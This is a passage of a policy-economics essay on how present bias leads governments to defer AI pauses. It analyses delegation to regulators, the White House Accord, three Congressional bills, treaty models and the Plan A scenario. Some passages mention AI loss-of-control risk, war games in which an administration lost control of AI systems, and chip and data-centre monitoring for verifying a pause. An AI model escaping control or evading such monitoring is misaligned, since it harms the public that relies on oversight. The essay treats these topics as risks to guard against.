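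Congress changed the default in American drug law in 1962. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. After the drug had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress abolished automatic approval.

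A deadline for the regulator can bring back some of the old pressure to approve. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the result. An AI law that treated the regulator's silence as consent after 60 days would restore the default that Congress abandoned for drugs.

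### Choosing someone with different priorities

Economists worked out the case for delegation while studying inflation. A government can briefly raise employment by letting prices rise faster than people expected. Workers and firms learn to expect this, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Such a banker is less tempted to create surprise inflation, so people expect less of it. But Rogoff found that this dislike should have a limit, because a banker who cared only about inflation would do too little for employment during an economic shock.

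The same idea works in the earlier example, where a pause costs 10 and brings 14 at a dangerous threshold or 2 at a harmless one, and a government with a β of 0.7 never pauses. Suppose the government hands the decision to a regulator with the same present bias who cares twice as much about the harm. The regulator values the pause at 0.7 × 28 − 10 = +9.6 at a dangerous threshold and 0.7 × 4 − 10 = −7.2 at a harmless one, so it makes the right choice both times. It would do so with any β above about 0.36, whereas the small penalty considered earlier failed at a β of 0.5.

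Rogoff's warning also applies here. The same regulator would order a pause that costs 10 and brings a benefit of only 8, because it would value that benefit at 11.2.

Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation only relocates the problem, because the government that appointed the banker can still change the arrangement. Likewise, delegating the original pause works only if overruling the regulator is slow or would make ministers lose more than the 1.6 they would gain by it.

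The evidence from central banks at first looked strong. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) studied 72 countries and found that legal independence was linked to low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often governments replaced the head of the central bank was a better predictor of inflation.

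Critics doubted that central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that countries whose financial industry strongly opposes inflation tend to get both low inflation and an independent central bank. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, found that independence explained little once they accounted for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, found that reforms reduced inflation most in countries with moderate constraints on politicians. Governments under weak constraints could ignore the reform, while those under strong constraints already had fairly good policy.

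If Posen is right, an AI regulator will need a lasting group of supporters who want it to say no. Central banks have such supporters in banks and pensioners, who lose money when prices rise. An AI regulator may have a harder time finding them, because the people a pause protects may never learn that it protected them.

### A target as clear as inflation

Central banks also have a numerical target. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, and anyone can compare it with a target of 2 per cent. A legislature can therefore let a bank decide how to act and still judge the result.

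An AI regulator's natural target is the annual probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can observe. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 60 per cent, and if it is 1 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the regulator had done its job.

The July version of FRONTIER set the standard that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. The regulator would have to estimate both, and two estimates made in good faith could differ a hundredfold. A legislature could instead base the standard on things people can count, such as computing power, serious incidents, or the days between finishing a model and using it for research. Such measures make it easier to catch a regulator that is giving way, but developers can satisfy them without becoming safer.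 They would suit a modest limit on the pace of development better than a judgement that a particular model is too dangerous to build.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force.

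By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that misses a date faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

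The Accord therefore discourages deferral only through the embarrassment of missing a published date. That may be enough here, because hiring an auditor is cheap, but it would not be enough for a pause. Companies that meet both deadlines will have shown very little about whether they would accept a pause. The auditors could matter more if their findings became grounds for a later order. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. At the Accord's launch, however, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

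### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place, but Congress has passed none of them.

FRONTIER, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, sets no binding federal safety standards and allows release by default. In the July version, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The referral would make deferral slightly harder, because the Secretary could no longer claim ignorance, but the Secretary would have no duty to act on it. Congress would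 receive a copy of every order, but the Office of Rep. Trahan lists no duty to explain a decision not to issue one.

A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding of danger. This seems to give a present-biased official repeated chances to stop, but it could also make a pause easier to start. Suppose a pause of three equal stretches costs 10 in total and brings a benefit of 12 only after all three, for instance because researchers need that long to fix a model. Only the first third of the cost is immediate, so the official values the cost at 3.3 + 0.7 × 6.7 = 8 and the benefit at 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. The official starts the pause, and each renewal is easier than the last because less of the cost remains. If each stretch instead brings its own benefit of 4, the official values that benefit at 0.7 × 4 =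 2.8, which is less than the immediate cost of 3.3, and never starts.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Act would change the default more than the other two bills, so it would clearly make deferral harder for releases. But an approval rule that applies only at release would not stop a company from using a model privately to build the next one, and calls for pacing are mainly about that use.

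The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, also covers private use. Government evaluators inside companies would test models before internal or external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous release. CAISI could also limit how fast developers' AI capabilities grow, which is the closest any proposal in Congress comes to a statutory speed limit. But the draft permits CAISI to set such limits without requiring it to, so the agency could put off doing so. Requiring CAISI to set a first limit by a fixed date would leave less room for deferral.

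Most of SAFE's measures would begin 18 months after it became law. Present bias is one possible explanation, since lawmakers who would reject a slowdown that began today may vote for one that begins later. The delay may help the bill pass, but it would also give companies time to build for models above the limit and to lobby for another postponement. If Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, most of it would start in July 2028. Forecasters cited earlier expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, so the limits could start after AI had crossed the threshold they were most needed for. The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but until the limits began, development would continue unless the Secretary ordered a halt.

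### The Commons committee

In Britain, a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* in November 2026. A Commons committee can question ministers and make recommendations, but it can't compel them to legislate. By convention the government replies within two months, so the report makes deferral harder because ministers have to defend their position in public. Jonathan Reynolds still ruled out a frontier AI law within weeks. Parliament could give such advice more force by requiring ministers to answer a permanent expert body every year, as it did with the Climate Change Committee.

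### Objections

The companies a regulator oversees have more money and expertise than it does, and a stronger interest in its decisions than anyone else. A captured regulator, one that has come to serve the industry, can be worse than not delegating. If it gave harm 80 per cent of the weight that ministers do, it would refuse a pause with a benefit of 17, which a government with a β of 0.7 would have carried out itself.

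Companies can also shape the law before a regulator exists. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Dividing power among authorities would partly address this, because a company would have to win over several of them instead of one. SAFE would have the government test models directly, and its sponsors call the bill a floor that states may build on (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

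Another worry is that too much independence would let unelected officials decide matters of great public importance. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should insulate an agency from politics only when they can give it a clear goal that reflects settled public preferences. AI regulation does not yet meet that test. A legislature could keep final authority by allowing itself to overrule the regulator in a recorded vote, which would be politically riskier than a quiet deferral.

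The American bills have the opposite weakness, because they put their main powers in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary the president can dismiss at any time. In the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary would also choose the official in charge of the new system, without Senate confirmation. Neither official is well placed to refuse a president who wants to defer.

Laws can also lock in errors, and a rule that suits the AI models of 2026 may be useless or harmful by 2028. Expiring orders and scheduled reviews limit the damage, but they also create more opportunities to defer. Where officials can't yet tell which rules will last, it makes sense to set the procedure in the statute, such as who tests and who must approve, and leave the technical limits to the regulator.

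A legislature that can pass a law can amend it. In Britain, a government with a majority can do so quickly. In the United States, a repeal normally needs both houses, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. These requirements protect existing laws but also make new ones hard to pass.

Congress can weaken an American law more easily by leaving it unfunded. An earlier draft of FRONTIER authorised $100 million a year and let the agency pay technical experts above normal government rates. As *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* notes, the July version dropped both but gave the new office 180 days to write its main rules. An approval system might still work without adequate funding, since models would wait while applications piled up, but a regulator that has to find the danger and prove it in court would not.

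## Treaties between present-biased states

If a government doubts that its successors will keep a law, it can put the same promise in a treaty, so that foreign governments also object if a successor breaks it. Economists usually assume that a state signs a treaty to get other states to act. A present-biased government may also sign because it wants its own successors to act and can't otherwise make them.

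Harstad and Kessler built their model to study this second motive. In it, turnover in office makes governments act as if they were present-biased. Each country first decides whether to join a treaty on pollution. The members then agree how much effort each will make from the next period onward. In countries that do not join, the party in power does whatever suits it at the time.

A government needs a treaty to bind its successors only if it cannot do so at home. Harstad and Kessler argue that domestic promises are weaker than treaties because a government that breaks its own country's rule can skip the punishment and start again without persuading anyone else, while one that breaks a treaty has to persuade its partners to forgive it.

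### Why deep treaties stay small

In a deep treaty, each member fully accounts for the harm it causes every other member. The more members there are, the more each must do, and this discourages others from joining.

To see why, suppose countries have no present bias and each unit of effort by any country spares every country a harm of 1. An effort of x places a burden of x²/2 on the country making it. A country acting alone makes an effort of 1, and each member of a treaty with m members makes an effort of m. If a third country joins a treaty of two, its effort rises from 1 to 3, which adds 4 to its burden. It gains 2 from its own extra effort and 2 because the other two members each do one unit more, so it breaks even. A fourth country would add 7.5 to its burden and gain only 6, so it stays out.

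Harstad and Kessler prove that when β is 1, a deep treaty can have at most three members, whatever share of the harm falls abroad. With present bias, the number of members m can be as large as

m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/(ε/γ)²)

where ε is the harm a country's pollution does to each other country, and γ is the harm it does at home. If β is 0.7 and the harm abroad is a quarter of the harm at home, the limit is 5.03, so five countries can join. If the harm is the same everywhere, ε/γ is 1 and the limit is 3.23, which still allows only three.

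Even a β close to zero would not bring in a fourth member when the harm is fully global, because the limit on membership never rises above 3.42. A planner with a β of 0.7 wants its successors to make about 43 per cent more effort than they will. But a four-member treaty on a global harm would require them to make four times the effort the planner wants. If the harm abroad were a quarter of the harm at home, the treaty would require only 1.75 times the effort the planner wants.

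Loss of control over AI might be a fully global harm, since a system that escaped in one country could spread to all others. If so, present bias adds no members to a deep AI treaty in this model. A government that mainly feared harms at home, such as mass unemployment or one company gaining too much power, would have more reason to join. With a β of 0.7, a fourth country joins once the harm abroad is below about 41 per cent of the harm at home.

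A limit of three members may matter less for AI than for the climate, because the United States and China do most of the frontier development. But the model leaves out race pressure, because a country that stays outside the treaty in the model benefits from the members' restraint but does not overtake them.

### Keeping the treaty

Harstad and Kessler next suppose that nobody can force a member to comply. If one falls short, there is some chance that the others abandon the treaty for good. Otherwise they carry on as before.

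Moderate present bias makes members more likely to comply. Without the treaty, a biased government's successors would do too little, so it has more to lose than an unbiased government. But the burden of complying is immediate and the collapse of the treaty comes later, so β discounts the punishment. A stronger bias also makes the treaty more demanding, because members agree to larger efforts to offset the bias. If β is below 1/δ − 1, no deep treaty can be sustained.

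The following limits come from their formulas and illustrative values. The discount factor δ is 0.9, the harm abroad is a tenth of the harm at home, and the other states have a 50% chance of abandoning the treaty after a breach.

| β | Most members willing to join | Most members who would comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | None |
| 0.7 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 12 | None |

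When β is 0.2, up to eleven countries would sign, but a treaty of more than seven would fall apart.

Present bias can also help two states keep a treaty about a fully global harm, although it would not lead other states to join. With the same δ, a government with a β of 1 complies only if it thinks there is at least a 56 per cent chance that a breach would end the treaty. The minimum falls to 45 per cent for a government with a β of 0.7, but rises to 60 per cent for one with a β of 0.2.

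### Treaties with fixed duties

Many treaties impose the same obligations on each member regardless of how many join. The Ramsar Convention on Wetlands took effect in 1975 with 23 countries and now has 172. Each new member must list at least one of its own wetlands for protection, but existing members do not have to do more. In Harstad and Kessler's model, governments with no present bias would not join such a treaty, because joining does not change what anyone else does.

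A present-biased government joins a treaty to bind its successors. It will accept any fixed duty that raises their effort by up to 2(1 − β)/β, which is 86 per cent when β is 0.7, though it would prefer an increase half that size. The upper limit does not depend on how much of the harm falls abroad, so present bias can bring many countries into a shallow AI treaty but adds none to a deep one.

Suppose each government would normally make developers wait 30 days before using a new model for AI research. If the waiting period is a fair measure of effort, governments with a β of 0.7 would all sign a treaty that required their successors to impose a wait of up to 55 days, though they would prefer about 43.

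Harstad and Kessler say that such a treaty is self-enforcing, because a member that withdraws is worse off in later periods. This holds if withdrawal takes effect only in the next period. If a government could leave at once but never return, their formulas imply that, with a δ of 0.9, the largest duty it would keep is a 74 per cent increase instead of 86 per cent. If it could leave today and rejoin tomorrow, no fixed duty would hold, because each government would avoid the duty itself and then commit its successors to it again. A treaty meant to bind successors therefore needs a notice period for withdrawal.

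The countries with the strongest present bias gain the most from joining a treaty. Harstad and Kessler think this may help explain why democracies, where power changes hands more often, are more likely than autocracies to sign environmental treaties. By the same reasoning, China's leaders would have little need for an AI treaty to bind their successors, and would need another reason to sign one. In their 2025 version, Harstad and Kessler also use the model to explain why other countries need not leave the Paris Agreement if the United States does, since their governments still want to bind their own successors.

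### Duties that begin later

The pledges in this model take effect one period after a government signs. If they took effect immediately, the government that signed would bear the burden itself, and fewer countries would join. Negotiators who want many signatures therefore have good reason to delay when the pledges take effect.

The planner in the original pause example would sign a treaty to pause later, because it values a later pause at +1.4, but it would want to postpone the pause when it was due. Many signatures on a treaty whose duties have not begun are therefore weak evidence that any state will fulfill those duties.

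A treaty also protects less well against this reversal when all its members reach the threshold at the same time. Suppose two governments with the same bias have agreed to pause on the same day. Each would gain 1.6 by postponing the pause, so neither has reason to punish the other, and they can amend the treaty together. Partners are more useful if they face their burdens at different times, because a government whose own burden is still a year away would want the others to keep their word.

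Negotiators could also impose part of the burden immediately. The planner would accept up to 1.4 of it on signing, which might be enough to admit inspectors and install monitoring equipment. If these steps made it harder to leave later, the treaty would be more likely to survive the due date.

### Ambitious treaties that may not last

Even governments without present bias may sign treaties that later fail. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016), a government negotiates a treaty shortly before an election, and the winner decides whether to comply or accept a sanction. A "green" party finds compliance less costly than the typical voter does, and a "brown" party finds it more costly. A strong treaty has a sanction large enough to make both parties comply, while a weak treaty's sanction is only enough to make the green party comply.

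Suppose, using invented numbers, that compliance costs the green party 8, the typical voter 10 and the brown party 12. If the sanction is 11.9, the brown party would not comply, but the voter would rather pay 10 than 11.9, so has a reason to elect the green party. If the sanction is 8.1, the voter would rather accept it than comply, so has a reason to elect the brown party. A green government therefore negotiates the larger sanction, and a brown government the smaller one. A strong treaty would give neither party an advantage, because both would comply.

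Battaglini and Harstad show that society is always better off with a strong treaty or none, but a government that cares enough about staying in office chooses a weak one. It also promises more than it would if it faced no election, because a larger promise makes up for the chance that nobody keeps it. They mention the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States signed but never ratified, and which Canada ratified and later abandoned.

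A government that negotiates an AI treaty for this reason might also hold back research that would make compliance cheaper. In one version of the model, investment in clean technology could lead both parties to comply, so the government limits it to preserve the difference between them. Cheap ways to verify what a data centre is doing could likewise lead both parties to comply with an AI treaty.

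This theory predicts that compliance depends on which party wins the election. Present bias predicts that even the party that signed the treaty will want to put off its obligations under it. If an American government promised a pause, won re-election and then deferred the pause, present bias would be the better explanation.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a delayed AI pause is Plan A, the course recommended in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each side declares its chips and lets the other inspect its data centres. The authors put the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the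 ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo.

The main pause is a delayed duty that would begin after the 2032 US presidential election and shortly before the 2036 one. Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred war games on AI, and in roughly two of them a new administration "let off the brakes" after several years of restraint and lost control of the resulting systems. Players in a game are not governments, but the danger they acted out is one to expect from both political turnover and weak treaties.

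Plan A also includes a pause of about six months in 2029, while the two countries set up their monitoring. The government that signs has to bear the burden of this pause itself, which makes the agreement harder to reach. But a government that accepts the pause gives better evidence of its intentions than one that only promises a pause for 2035.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own industry first and then invite China to do the same, partly because China would then take the talks more seriously. Lifland, writing for the project in December 2026, goes further and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations. The negotiations could lead to Plan A or to a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the stricter agreement,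 which would halt dangerous work until it could proceed safely.

Treaties between rivals often break down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A is therefore meant to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

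### How long rivals could keep a pause

A pause becomes harder to sustain as time passes, even if both countries keep it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind and makes most of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

During a joint pause, the gap in AI capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. If the follower then restarts in secret, it progresses faster than it could have before the pause, and its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year of pausing and 5.74 months after two. The leader therefore has less time to discover the breach and respond.

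More monitoring can make up for the lost time, but each country will pay for it only up to what it gains from the agreement. With the values Gan chose for illustration, the catch-up time must be at least 6.89 months, so the two countries can sustain cooperation until month 18.9. If they need two months to restart after discovering a breach, they can sustain it only until month 10.9.

Halving the price of monitoring makes cooperation possible until at least month 31.8. After that, the three-year pause in the example would end before a cheating follower could catch up, so the model no longer applies. Doubling the price rules out cooperation from the start. At the original price, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also do the same amount of safety research and verify it.

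Plan A's main pause lasts five years, much longer than any of these periods. The comparison is rough because Gan had no evidence for how much governments value survival and control. The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive in itself. In the same scenario, a leader that waited until the scheduled restart would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

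### Adding present bias to the pause

The governments in Gan's game have no present bias. How a β of 0.7 would affect them depends on which costs come first.

Suppose governments pay for monitoring at each review of the pause, and everything else they gain or lose comes later. On the day of a review, a biased government counts the gains from cooperation at 70 per cent of their value, so the most it will pay for monitoring falls by 30 per cent. The catch-up time then has to be at least 9.8 months for cooperation to continue, and cooperation ends between months 7 and 8 instead of at month 18.9. The same government would have signed the agreement while the monitoring bills were still in the future. If it was naive, it would have expected to keep paying until month 18.9.

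Present bias has the opposite effect if spending on AI development is also immediate. In Gan's example, a country spends 0.8 if it races and 0.2 if it pauses, so pausing saves it money straight away. Present bias makes pausing more attractive and a secret programme less so, because the programme costs money now and its benefits come later. With a β of 0.7, cooperation would last until about month 28.

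A stronger bias would undo this benefit. To respond to a breach it has discovered, a country must restart its own programme, giving up an extra 0.6 immediately for a later gain of 1. It does so only if its β is above 0.6. Below that, its rival can cheat without fearing a response, however good the monitoring is.

The case in which pausing saves money probably fits governments less well, because companies pay for most AI development and ministers would soon hear about lost revenue and falling share prices. The model omits these losses, which make a pause costly at once, as in the original pause example.

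Plan A would also make the penalty for breaking the agreement immediate. Each country's new chips would need regular codes from the other country to keep working, or each would build its new data centres where the other could seize them. A government that broke the agreement could lose its newest computing power within days, too soon for beta to reduce the weight of the loss. But the country that cut off the codes would expect to lose its own new chips in return. A present-biased government might put off cutting off the codes too, and a rival that expected it to hesitate would have less reason to comply.
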